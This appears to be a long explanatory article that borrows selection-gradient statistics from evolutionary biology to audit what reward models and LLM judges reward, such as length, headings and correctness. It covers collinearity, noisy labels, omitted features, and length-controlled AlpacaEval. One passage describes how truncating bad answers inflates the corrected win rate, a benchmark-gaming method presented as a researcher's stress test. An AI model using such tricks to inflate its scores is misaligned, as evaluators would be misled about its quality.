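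The chance of detecting a selection gradient also depends on how the traits correlate. Hersch and Phillips found that adding a second trait makes direct selection easier to detect when one of three correlations (each trait with fitness, and the traits with each other) has the opposite sign to the other two. Length, headings and score tend to correlate positively with one another, which is the unfavourable case.

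*In search of the best methods for multivariate selection analysis* (Morrissey, 2014) describes this problem in Soay lambs, using years when much of the flock died. Survival clearly covaried with body mass, leg length and horn length, but the regression could not reliably divide the selection among them. Morrissey warns against reading non-significant gradients as evidence that there was no selection. The same caution applies when a reward model's scores clearly rise with length and headings together but neither coefficient is significant.

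Morrissey also shows that noise makes total selection look too strong. A common summary of its strength is the norm of the gradient, √(β₁² + … + βₙ²). Suppose every true coefficient has size b and every estimate has an independent error with standard deviation s. An average squared estimate is then b² + s², because errors in either direction add to the square. The estimated norm is too large by a factor of about

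√(1 + s²/b²)

In selection studies the standard errors are often as large as the coefficients, which leads to overestimating the coefficients' size by a factor of √2, or around 40%. Correlated traits increase the overestimate further. If two teams audit the same reward model, the team with far fewer responses will tend to find that the scores depend more strongly on the features.

### Dropping or combining features

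Dropping one of the overlapping features can make the estimate for the other precise but wrong. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, leaving out headings gives length a coefficient of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.05, although its true weight is 0. Dropping a feature can even reverse a sign. Sztepanacz and Houle simulated two predictors with true coefficients of 5 and −2 and a correlation of 0.7. When they left the first predictor out of the regression, the second one's estimated coefficient was +0.35.

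Principal component analysis keeps some information about every feature by replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by variance. For length and headings alone, still with a correlation of 0.95 and true weights of 0 and 0.5, the first component is their sum divided by √2 (variance 1.95). The second is length minus headings, divided by √2 (variance 0.05). Regressing the score on both components gives coefficients of 0.354 and −0.354. Few responses are long without headings or short with many, so the second coefficient has a standard error about six times as large as the first.

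Many biologists avoided this method because a coefficient on a mixture of traits is hard to interpret. Chong, Fung and Stinchcombe (2018), in *A note on measuring natural selection on principal component scores*, explain how to convert the results back to the original traits:

β = EA

Each column of the matrix E holds the weights that define one component, and A lists the components' coefficients. Keeping both components gives length a coefficient of (0.354 − 0.354)/√2 = 0 and headings (0.354 + 0.354)/√2 = 0.5. These are the ordinary regression coefficients, with all their uncertainty. Dropping the second component removes most of that uncertainty and gives each feature 0.354/√2 = 0.25. But because the features are so similar, the method would split the 0.5 equally between them whatever the true division.

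Chong and colleagues sensibly advise checking whether a component predicts fitness before dropping it. In this example, however, with 400 responses, the check would miss the second component's effect about two-thirds of the time.

Their own data show how much the choice of method matters. They grew 50 lines of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* and counted the fruits. Plants that flowered earlier flowered for longer, with a correlation of −0.95 between the date of first flowering and the duration. Sztepanacz and Houle later reanalysed the data with ridge regression and the lasso. Both methods minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients in ridge regression and λ times the sum of their absolute values in the lasso. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, while the lasso can set some to exactly zero. The elastic net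 combines the two penalties.

| Method | Flowering date | Flowering duration |
|---|---|---|
| Each trait on its own | −0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |
| Ordinary regression on all five traits | −0.30 ± 0.19 | 0.05 ± 0.18 |
| Four of five principal components | −0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.06 |
| Ridge regression | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Lasso | −0.37 | 0 |
| Elastic net | −0.25 | 0.05 |

Chong and colleagues conclude from the principal components that selection acts about equally strongly on both traits, in opposite directions. They also say that the strong correlation between the traits probably explains why the two estimates are so similar, which seems to undercut the conclusion. The lasso attributes the whole effect to flowering date. Sztepanacz and Houle compared how well the methods predicted fruit production in held-out lines, but there were only seven or eight of these, and the differences were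 not significant. The ordinary regression describes the evidence best, because its large standard errors reflect how little the data show about dividing the effect between the traits.

### What ridge regression and the lasso are good for

Sztepanacz and Houle ran simulations with 4 to 17 traits and 100 to 1,000 individuals. When the variance inflation factors (VIFs) were high, ordinary regression greatly overestimated the total strength of selection, by as much as three times in one set of simulations. Ridge regression and the lasso estimated the strength more accurately. They also improved the estimated direction of selection, but only by about 10 degrees in small samples and a few degrees in large ones.

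The results for individual traits were much less encouraging. When selection acted on only some of the traits, the lasso and the elastic net classified a trait correctly about 55% of the time. Sztepanacz and Houle explain that these methods keep whichever traits predict fitness well in combination, which may not be the traits under selection. Ordinary regression did at least as well at getting the signs right. The penalised methods are therefore suitable for predicting scores or estimating a reward model's overall dependence on a set of features, but not for determining whether it rewards a particular feature, such as length or headings.

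In the example with only length and headings, 400 responses and λ = 20, ridge regression gives average coefficients of 0.12 for length and 0.37 for headings. The penalty pulls the two coefficients together, so length gets a positive weight even though it is not directly rewarded. Sztepanacz and Houle suggest exempting a trait from the penalty when a researcher wants an unbiased estimate for it, but this does not work when the trait overlaps with others that are still penalised. Exempting length here raises its false weight from 0.12 to 0.16, because length absorbs even more of the weight that the penalty removes from headings.

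The advice to publish penalised estimates next to the ordinary ones and their standard errors is more useful. *Natural selection on floral volatiles and other traits*, a field study of floral scents, similarly used three methods because none was ideal for its data. If the methods disagree about a feature, as they do for flowering duration, no single method's result deserves much weight.

### Collecting different responses

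The data don't show how the reward model scores long answers without headings or short answers with many headings, and no method of analysis can add that information. Those answers matter in practice because a policy may start writing them during training. *Collinearity*, a review written for ecologists, warns that predictions outside the range of the data are likely to be seriously wrong when predictors are this closely correlated.

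A language model can write the kinds of answer missing from the data, such as long answers without headings, and a small number of them can make the estimates much more precise. If length and headings are the only features and have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of length's coefficient is 0.16 with 400 responses. Replacing 40 of those with responses in which length and headings are unrelated lowers the correlation to 0.855 and the standard error to 0.10. Reaching the same precision with only the original kind of response would take about 1,100 responses in total.

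The new responses change the audit distribution, so the researcher should report what was added. Adding them still seems the best of these remedies for reward models, because it takes little effort and does not require guessing how to divide credit among overlapping features.

### How noise moves weight between features

Suppose the researcher counts headings with a faulty script. The recorded count is H* = H + e, where H is the true count and the errors e average zero and are unrelated to the features and the score. The reliability ρ = Var(H)/Var(H*) is the share of the variance in H* that comes from the true count.

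In a regression on headings alone, the errors do not change the covariance with the score, but they increase the variance of the feature from Var(H) to Var(H)/ρ. The slope is therefore

Cov(H, R) / [Var(H)/ρ] = ρ × (true slope)

Random errors in measuring a feature shrink its estimated slope, which statisticians call attenuation. With a reliability (ρ) of 0.7, the slope comes out 30% too small. A slope per standard deviation shrinks less, to √ρ or 0.84 of its true value, because the errors also make the standard deviation larger.

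Biologists have often ignored how unreliable their trait measurements are. *Most Published Selection Gradients Are Underestimated* (Dingemanse, Araya-Ajoy and Westneat, 2021) reviewed ten years of estimates in the journal *Evolution* and found that 59% relied on traits measured only once. Reliability varies widely between traits. The paper's table of studies includes a reliability of 0.9 for the area of a warbler's face mask and 0.06 for the length of a whine in a treehopper's song. At 0.06, the estimated standardised gradient is only a quarter of its true size.

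Measurement error shrinks the estimated coefficient of a squared term even more than that of a linear one, so a peak appears farther from the average than it is. If heading counts are normally distributed and the score peaks at three headings above the mean, the peak estimated from counts with a reliability of 0.7 will be about 4.3 headings above the mean.

When a regression includes several features, some of the effect lost to measurement error reappears in the coefficients of the other features. In the three-feature example, with the original correlation of 0.6 between length and headings, true headings have a variance of 1, of which length and correctness cannot predict 0.576/0.91 = 0.633. A reliability of 0.7 means an error variance of 1/0.7 − 1 = 0.429. The regression estimates the effect of headings only from the part of the measured count that length and correctness do not predict.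 True headings account for 0.633/(0.633 + 0.429), or 60%, of the variance in that part, and error accounts for the rest. The coefficient on headings is therefore 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30.

The missing 0.20 goes to the other features according to how well they predict the true number of headings. A regression of true headings on length and correctness has slopes of 0.626 and −0.088. So length gets 0.20 × 0.626 = 0.13, and correctness falls from 1.0 to 0.98. The reward model appears to reward length, although it doesn't and the script measured length perfectly. (Omitting headings altogether is the extreme case, with a reliability of zero.)

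Correctness will often be the noisiest measurement, since word counts are exact. If correctness has a reliability of 0.7 and the other two measurements are perfect, the estimates are 0.12 for length, 0.46 for headings and 0.68 for correctness.

### Overlap and noise together

Overlap makes the transfer much larger. With a correlation of 0.95, length and correctness leave only 0.06 of the variance of headings unexplained, and an error variance of 0.429 swamps it:

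| Feature | True weight | Noisy headings, correlation 0.6 | Noisy headings, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Headings | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The regression now attributes nearly all of the effect of headings to length. The usual diagnostic doesn't reveal the problem either, because random errors weaken the recorded correlation between length and headings from 0.95 to about 0.79. Length's VIF therefore drops from 18.2 to 3.2, which many researchers would accept. With 400 responses, length's coefficient has a standard error of 0.09, so the estimate is nearly five standard errors from its true value of zero. A larger sample would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

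*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) shows the same transfer in a simulation. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. Human preference depends on content quality, not length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content quality. Regressing preference on these two measurements gives length a false weight of about 0.53.

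Length gets a weight because the measure of content is noisy. Fokoué attributes the weight to the hidden common cause, which does make length correlate with content, but the weight would be zero if content were measured exactly. If the hidden variable and every source of noise have variance 1, the calculation used for headings gives length a weight of 0.4, so 0.53 is about what one would expect.

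As a remedy, Fokoué uses double machine learning, removing what length predicts from both measured content and preference and then relating the remainders. He reports a weight of about zero for length, but this procedure doesn't estimate one. The resulting reward ignores length only because he left length out of it. In a linear model, the procedure gives measured content the same coefficient as the original regression, so that coefficient is still too small. To estimate length's weight, he would have to remove what measured content predicts from both length and preference and then relate those remainders, which in a linear model gives 0.53 again.

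In the simulation, the regression is itself the reward model, so padding an answer would raise its score even though people don't care about length. A reward model that is bad at judging correctness can predict preferences better by relying on length, which may partly explain why the models that Singhal and colleagues studied relied on it. In an audit, the same calculation can make a reward model that ignores length appear to reward it, because the researcher's labels are noisy. A regression coefficient alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

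### Measuring the same response more than once

Removing the bias requires an estimate of the noise, which usually comes from measuring the same thing repeatedly. Dingemanse and colleagues tested three corrections that need these repeated measurements and found that all three gave accurate results. Errors-in-variables models, which estimate the noise and the slope together, were the most precise.

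Measurement error can be corrected in the matrix P. Noise in the headings count raises its variance from 1 to 1.43, and subtracting the error variance of 0.43 before inverting P recovers the true weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. But the correction depends on a good estimate of the reliability, especially when features overlap. If length and headings have a correlation of 0.95 and the researcher puts the reliability at 0.6 instead of 0.7, the corrected weights are 0.87 for length and −0.36 for headings. The corrected matrix also implies an impossible correlation of 1.03 between the two features, which should at least alert the researcher to the problem.

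Averaging repeated labels is simpler but leaves some bias. If one label has a reliability of 0.7, the mean of two has a reliability of 0.82 and the mean of four has 0.90. It takes about nine labels to reach 0.95.

Dobson, Pick and colleagues (2026), in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, describe a more general approach. Their models treat traits and fitness as joint outcomes and estimate a separate slope at each level of the data, for example between individuals and between repeated measurements of one individual. An ordinary regression slope is an average of these, weighted by each level's share of the trait's variance. For a reward model with repeated labels, this becomes

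overall slope = ρ × (slope between responses) + (1 − ρ) × (slope between labels of one response)

Relabelling a response does not change its score, so the slope within responses is zero and the overall slope is ρ times the slope between responses, as in the attenuation formula. A multi-response model avoids this attenuation by estimating the slope between responses directly.

Dobson and colleagues mainly want to detect misleading correlations. They expect a trait that really affects fitness to have the same slope at every level, apart from complications such as measurement error. With reward scores, prompts form another level, and researchers remove it by subtracting each prompt's means. This also makes the measurements less reliable. If half of the real variation in headings is between prompts, subtracting the means removes that half but leaves the labelling noise, so a reliability of 0.7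 falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 0.54. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability within prompts, since an estimate from the whole dataset will be too high.

### Labels from a language model

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often have a language model label each response for features such as correctness or politeness. These labels can break the assumptions behind attenuation. So can other automatic labels, such as those from sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity.

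When a feature is recorded as a yes-or-no label, how much grading errors weaken its coefficient depends on how common the feature is as well as on the grader's accuracy. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time about both correct and incorrect answers. If half the answers are correct, the difference in mean score between the answers it labels correct and those it labels incorrect is 80% of the true difference. If 90% of the answers are correct, half of those it labels incorrect are actually correct, and the figure drops to 49%.

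Errors that depend on other features are harder to deal with. Suppose the grader gives longer answers too much credit, so its correctness label is C* = C + 0.2L. The true reward is 0.5H + C, which equals 0.5H + C* − 0.2L. A regression of the reward on H, C* and L would therefore give length a weight of −0.2, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalises length.

A real grader would probably make random errors as well. If they have the same variance as before, 0.429, they push length's weight up by 0.12, while the grader's preference for long answers pulls it down by 0.14. The estimate is −0.01, which is almost correct only because the two effects nearly cancel. Correctness still gets a weight of only 0.68 instead of 1.0. With a slightly different grader, length's false weight could be clearly positive or clearly negative.

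Asking the same grader again does not help, because it will probably favour long answers every time. Its labels will agree with each other, so a researcher who measures reliability by agreement will overestimate their quality. A different grader may help if it makes different mistakes, but two language models can easily share a preference for long or confident answers.

A more direct check is to have experts verify a few hundred labels and see whether the grader's errors depend on length, headings or style. The researcher can then correct for any pattern. The researcher can also check whether the errors correlate with the reward score among answers with the same verified features. If the grader and the reward model come from the same base model, both may rate the same wrong answers highly, and the coefficient on correctness will then be too high. These checks are fairly easy for mathematics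 problems with known answers and for code with tests. They are much harder for essays and advice, where the experts may also disagree.

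## Features left out and features that act through others

Perfect labels for the measured features do not correct for a feature that nobody measured. In the three-feature example, length has a true weight of 0. A researcher who measures length and correctness perfectly but never counts headings will still estimate length's weight at 0.31, however large the sample.

### How a missing feature changes the other coefficients

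Suppose the score is R = β_A A + β_M M, and the researcher measures A but not M. Least squares can split M into a part that A predicts and a remainder that has no correlation with A, so M = mA + remainder. Substituting this into the score gives

R = (β_A + mβ_M)A + β_M × remainder

The remainder acts as noise, and a regression on A alone gives β_A + mβ_M. The error is mβ_M, the slope of the missing feature on the measured one times the missing feature's weight. With several measured features, m becomes a list of partial slopes. Length and correctness predict headings with slopes of 0.626 and −0.088, and headings have a weight of 0.5, so leaving out headings adds 0.626 × 0.5 = 0.31 to the coefficient on length and subtracts 0.04 from the coefficient on correctness.

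| Features in the regression | Length | Headings | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Length and correctness | 0.31 | – | 0.96 |
| Length and headings | 0.38 | 0.38 | – |
| Length only | 0.60 | – | – |

Length and headings seem to earn the same reward when the regression leaves out correctness. A good fit is weak evidence that no relevant feature is missing, since the regression without headings still explains 88% of the variance in the scores.

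Adding a missing feature does not always help. Suppose a reward model gives headings a weight of 0.5, repetition −0.6 and length 0. Length has a correlation of 0.6 with headings and 0.5 with repetition, while headings and repetition are uncorrelated. A regression on length alone gives the correct coefficient, 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, because the errors from omitting headings and repetition happen to cancel. Adding headings to the regression leaves only the error from repetition, so length's coefficient becomes −0.47 and that of headings 0.78.

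According to *Morphology, Performance and Fitness* (Arnold, 1983), leaving out an unmeasured trait does not bias another trait's selection gradient if the two are uncorrelated. This holds for a regression on one trait, but it can fail when the missing trait correlates with another trait in the regression. In the same example, repetition and headings are uncorrelated, yet leaving out repetition raises the headings coefficient from 0.5 to 0.78, because among answers of equal length, those with more headings have less repetition.

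In *The Effect of Unmeasured Confounders*, Walker (2014) simulated studies that measured only some of the traits affecting an outcome. Adding a missing trait improved the estimates only 55% of the time. The error from missing traits was much larger than the sampling error, and bigger samples barely reduced it. Small true effects were often estimated as large. Confidence intervals were most misleading in large samples, where they narrow around the wrong value. This is a serious problem for audits of reward models, because scoring another 50,000 responses is easy and makes every coefficient look precise.

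### Environments, prompts and writers

In biology, the missing variable is often the environment. Rich soil may make plants both taller and more fertile, and good condition may give male birds both longer tails and more mates. Mark Rausher drew attention to this problem in 1992. A biologist can measure the soil, or an animal's condition, and add it to the regression as if it were another trait, though Svensson notes that this is not always feasible.

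Another remedy is to study families whose members grow up in different places. Their environments partly average out, so a biologist can estimate the genetic covariance between height and seed number. As Stinchcombe and colleagues explain, this removes the environmental part of the association but still mixes direct with indirect selection, a point Dobson and colleagues also make. Height could covary genetically with fitness simply because the genes for height also affect another trait that influences fitness.

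The prompt can affect both a response's features and its score. Subtracting the prompt's average feature values and average score from those of each response removes whatever all its responses share, such as the topic. But the topic can also change how a feature affects the score. Headings may raise the score of a tutorial and lower that of a condolence letter, and a single coefficient averages the two effects.

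Subtracting prompt means does not remove the influence of which model wrote an answer, because preference datasets often collect answers to the same prompt from several language models. A strong model may write answers that are longer, better organised and more often correct. The reward model receives only the text, so the identity of the model that wrote it can affect the score only through traits like these, most of which nobody has measured.

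Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models do pick up such habits. For each of two preference datasets, they trained small reward models on 25 subsets, so that 20 models trained on each comparison and five did not. They looked for features that predicted how well the models reproduced people's choices on comparisons they had and had not trained on. In the PRISM dataset, whose answers came from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written the answer. When a user had rejected an answer from a generally popular model, the reward models did much worse on the comparison if they had not trained on it. They seem to have learned which models' styles people usually prefer and memorised the exceptions.

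In the second dataset, one language model wrote all the answers to a given prompt, which rules out this shortcut. The reward models predicted the choices of less educated users poorly in this dataset, and almost all of those users had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, and suspect that the models had memorised something specific to the group. The researchers measured how well the models predicted choices, not what raised the scores, and they describe their results as associations.

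A researcher can check for this problem by comparing slopes within and between writers, as Dobson and colleagues do for individual animals. Suppose that among one model's answers to a prompt, an extra 100 words goes with 0.1 more points, but models whose answers average 100 words longer score a full point higher. If half the variation in length lies between models, an ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.55 points per 100 words. The gap between 0.1 and 1 suggests that the models differ in something else the reward depends on. Even the 0.1 may be too high, since one model's longer answers can also be its better ones.

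### Direct and total effects

Sometimes leaving out a feature is the right choice. Suppose that adding one unit of detail to an answer makes it 0.6 units longer, and that both features raise the score:

```
detail ----- 0.6 ----> length ----- 0.3 ----> score
detail ---------------- 0.4 ----------------> score
```

This is a path diagram, in which each arrow shows how much one variable changes the next. The direct effect of detail is 0.4, and the route through length adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, for a total effect of 0.58. If both features have variance 1, a regression on detail and length gives detail a coefficient of 0.4, and a regression on detail alone gives 0.58. The extra 0.18 is part of detail's effect here, although the formula for missing features treats it as an error. Controlling for length therefore leaves out nearly a third of the total effect.

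The data cannot show which reading is right. Length and detail might go together for any of three reasons, all of which give the same correlation of 0.6, the same selection differentials and the same β:

| Why long answers have more detail | Total effect of detail | Total effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Adding detail makes an answer longer | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Aiming for length makes the writer add detail | 0.40 | 0.54 |
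| Some writers supply more of both | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The biologists' vocabulary makes this easy to miss. In all three rows, 0.18 of detail's selection differential counts as indirect selection, but detail causes that 0.18 only in the first row.

Arnold faced the same structure in snakes. The length of a jaw bone affects a snake's survival through the size of the prey it can swallow, so he proposed a chain from morphology through performance to fitness. The selection gradient on the bone is then the product of two slopes:

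selection gradient = (effect of bone on swallowing) × (effect of swallowing on fitness)

If an extra millimetre of bone lets a snake swallow prey 2 mm larger around, and each extra millimetre of prey girth raises relative fitness by 0.05, the gradient for the bone is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. When a bone affects several kinds of performance, its gradient is the sum of the products for each kind. Splitting the gradient this way helps biologists because they can measure the effect of bone on swallowing in a laboratory and need fieldwork only for the effect of swallowing on fitness. Arnold knew of no study that had measured both.

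Suppose a biologist puts jaw length and swallowing ability into one regression. If jaw length acts only through swallowing ability, its coefficient is 0, but it would be 0.10 if swallowing ability were left out. Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, points out that both numbers are correct, and that they differ because of a more or less arbitrary decision about which traits to include, not because of a missing confounder. He therefore defines an extended selection gradient, η, as the total effect of a trait, which stays the same whether or not the study includes the traits it acts through.

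To calculate it, a researcher lists the direct effects of the features on one another in a matrix b. Then

Φ = (I − b)⁻¹ and η = Φᵀβ

where I is the identity matrix, Φ adds up every route from one feature to another, and Φᵀ is Φ with its rows and columns exchanged. In the example, the only entry in b is the 0.6 from detail to length. So η is 1 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for detail and 0.3 for length.

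Morrissey applied this to 1,284 female Soay lambs. Weight in August had a substantial direct effect on surviving the winter, while being a twin had little or none. But twins were lighter at birth and in August, so being a twin lowered survival overall. Morrissey argues that η is closer than β to what Sober meant by "selection for" a trait. That seems right in this case, because a twin's disadvantage is real even though it works through body weight.

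A lamb is born before it is weighed in August, so the causal arrow can only run from birth to weight. A response's detail and length have no such order, because both exist as soon as the response is written. An arrow from detail to length means that adding detail makes the response longer, but whether it does depends on the editor. If the editor cuts a sentence for every one added, there is no arrow. Defining the total effect of a text feature therefore requires specifying how the feature is changed.

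### Controlling for a consequence

Trying to isolate the direct effect can also introduce an error. Suppose a researcher randomly asks a language model for more or less detail. Comparing the scores gives the total effect of detail, 0.58, without any controls. To get the direct effect, the researcher adds length to the regression. But the answers also differ in how much they ramble, and each unit of rambling adds a unit of length and directly lowers the score by 0.5. Among answers with equal detail, the longer ones ramble more, so the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and detail a coefficient of 0.7. This estimate of detail's direct effect is larger than the total effect, although the true direct effect is 0.4. Random assignment of detail makes the first comparison valid, but the regression also controls for length, which was not randomly assigned.

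*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in language models, faced a similar case. Removing one internal direction associated with empathy shortened a Gemma model's answers to 66 words on average, compared with 100 when random directions were removed. A language-model judge's empathy ratings also fell, but most of the drop in one of them disappeared after controlling for length and prompt. A separate classifier that did not reward length still showed a drop. The study relies on this classifier and acknowledges that adjusting for length cannot rule out other changes that followed the removal. Using a second measure that is insensitive to length, when one exists, is a sensible way to address the problem.

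### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known attempt to remove length from preference scores is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a correction to the AlpacaEval benchmark. AlpacaEval gives a chatbot 805 instructions, and a language-model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate. The paper showed how easily length could change this score. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

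Their correction is a logistic regression with three terms:

P(chatbot's answer wins) = σ(a + c × tanh(d/SD) + q)

Here a is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, and d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The function tanh flattens towards 1 and −1, so very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. Each chatbot has its own coefficient c. The term q accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

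For a chatbot with a = 0.2 and c = 0.8, on an instruction where q = 0, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.2), or 55%, when its answer is as long as the baseline's. If its answer is one standard deviation longer, the chance rises to σ(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 69%.

Dubois and colleagues interpret the result as a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing one thing while holding something it influences at a chosen value. Here, the change is replacing the baseline with the chatbot, and the length difference is held at zero. Nothing else is held fixed, so a chatbot that wins because of its headings, lists or confident tone keeps that advantage. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include terms for other biases.

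The interpretation has the same weakness as the rambling example, since it requires that no unmeasured property affects both the length of an answer and the verdict. Dubois and colleagues found that someone could deliberately break this condition by cutting bad answers down to a few characters and leaving good ones alone. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict many wins at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised the corrected win rate to 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. A penalty on c lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, which only partly fixes the problem.

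The data must also contain answers of roughly equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval never checks this. If a chatbot's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation from the assumed curve.

The correction still worked well for its purpose. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three styles of prompt after the correction. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for the improvement was moderate (p = 0.07). Several open models that had done well through long answers dropped in the ranking. The method remains in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), for example, reports scores from Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark whose Bradley–Terry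 model includes a length term.

### When equal length is the wrong comparison

A direct effect is the wrong quantity when the extra length contains something readers want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length mostly acts through the amount of information in an answer. When they pasted three copies of GPT-4's answer together, the result was longer but lost more often than it won. (Repetition is a fault in itself, so the test does not isolate length perfectly.)

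They also asked people to compare GPT-4's standard answers with answers it wrote under other instructions. The last column comes from a second comparison, in which the reference answers were of similar length:

| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
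| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable because the length-controlled rates differ from the first column by 24, 7 and 17 points. But the first column includes whatever people gained from the longer answers, which the correction is meant to remove. The last column is a fairer comparison, and the gaps there are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The correction therefore comes fairly close to a direct effect in two of the three cases, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which answers people preferred overall.

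Some sensitivity to length also remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long its answers had to be. This could mean the assumed curve is wrong, or that the model writes better content at some lengths.

Experiments with length face a related difficulty. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares outputs of deliberately different quality, and in 99.3% of its human comparisons the better output was also longer. It therefore also tested versions rewritten so that the better outputs were shorter. The win rate of the excellent outputs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The two rates average 57.0%, so balancing length leaves 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The other 13.3 points were associated with length. The study does not call them bias, because longer outputs may have contained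 more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed the quality of the outputs.

The same choice arises for individual features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed. This works for a feature such as politeness, which takes few words, but for worked examples it leaves out the part of their effect that comes from added length. A developer who wants to know whether adding examples will raise the score needs the total effect, since a policy can write longer answers to fit them in. Someone checking whether a reward model rewards padding needs the direct effect of length, with the content held fixed. Publishing the coefficient both with and without controlling for length would serve both readers.

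### Whether selection gradients are causal

Biologists have argued since the 1980s about whether a selection gradient measures a cause, and Svensson reviews the criticisms. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw treated a gradient as only a provisional hypothesis. They wanted experiments because too many causal routes connect traits and fitness for observation to settle the question. Michael Wade and Susan Kalisz added in 1990 that showing a trait affects fitness does not explain why it does. In Svensson's example, crowding favours large voles and predators favour small ones, so finding the reason means studying or changing the environment too.

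Alan Grafen objected to the method in 1988 because biologists mostly want to know what a trait is for, and measuring current selection does not tell them. He said that to understand the spots on a butterfly's wing, they should add or remove spots. Svensson replies that a trait already at its best value is under stabilising selection, a form of current selection that Lande and Arnold's squared terms can detect.

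Arnold had defended the regression on other grounds. He accepted that an unmeasured trait might be the real target of selection and called this a major limitation, but he denied that correlational work was inferior to experiment. He argued that removing a body part shows what happens on an artificial scale, whereas predicting evolution requires knowing the effects of the variation that occurs in nature.

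Svensson argues that statistics alone cannot settle causation. For him, the key assumption is the path diagram implied by Lande and Arnold's regression, in which every trait has its own arrow to fitness, as Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) also show. If some traits act through others, the regression describes only the last step. On this view, β is causal when the diagram is right, but the regression cannot test the diagram.

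Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, goes further and treats the regression as pure description until someone chooses a comparison. He starts from an identity for the change in a mean between two populations:

change in mean = (old coefficients × change in feature means) + (new feature means × change in coefficients)

Economists use this decomposition to divide a wage gap into differences in education and differences in the pay associated with a given level of education. The identity holds whatever the causes are, but the division depends on which group's coefficients serve as the baseline.

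The curved reward from earlier, R = 2z − z², shows how much this can matter. Suppose training raises the mean length z from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1 throughout. The mean score rises from −1 to 0. The regression line is −1 + 2z before training and flat at 0 afterwards. With the old coefficients, +2 of the rise is attributed to longer answers (2 × 1) and −1 to the change in coefficients. With the new coefficients, 0 is attributed to longer answers and +1 to the change in coefficients. Both calculations add up exactly to the rise of 1, but both are wrong about its cause. Longer answers caused the whole rise, because the scoring function never changed. Frank concludes that causation enters only when someone interprets the coefficients as effects and decides what to hold fixed.

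Direct effects are easier to identify in reward models than in butterflies, because only the prompt and the response can affect the score. If a regression included every feature the score depends on, in the right functional form, its coefficients would be direct effects. No list of features is that complete, so Mitchell-Olds and Shaw's advice to treat a selection gradient as a hypothesis also applies to these coefficients. A researcher can test the hypothesis by editing a response and scoring it again.

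## What regressions on preference data have found

Most regressions on real preference data predict which of two responses a person picked, and a few predict a reward model's score. The regressions also control for different features, so the coefficients for the same feature in two regressions can measure different things.

### Length on its own

The simplest analyses use a single feature. Singhal and colleagues found that training raised both the reward-model scores and the lengths of answers. To measure how much of the rise in score remained at equal length, they grouped answers from before and after training by length into 20-token bands and calculated the rise in mean score within each band. They then averaged these rises, weighting each band by its number of answers.

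| Dataset | Total rise in score | Rise at equal length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the rise in reward came with the move to longer answers, and only 2% occurred among answers of similar length. The 2% figure is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. As with the raw correlations, the rise that came with longer answers may be due to features that accompany length.

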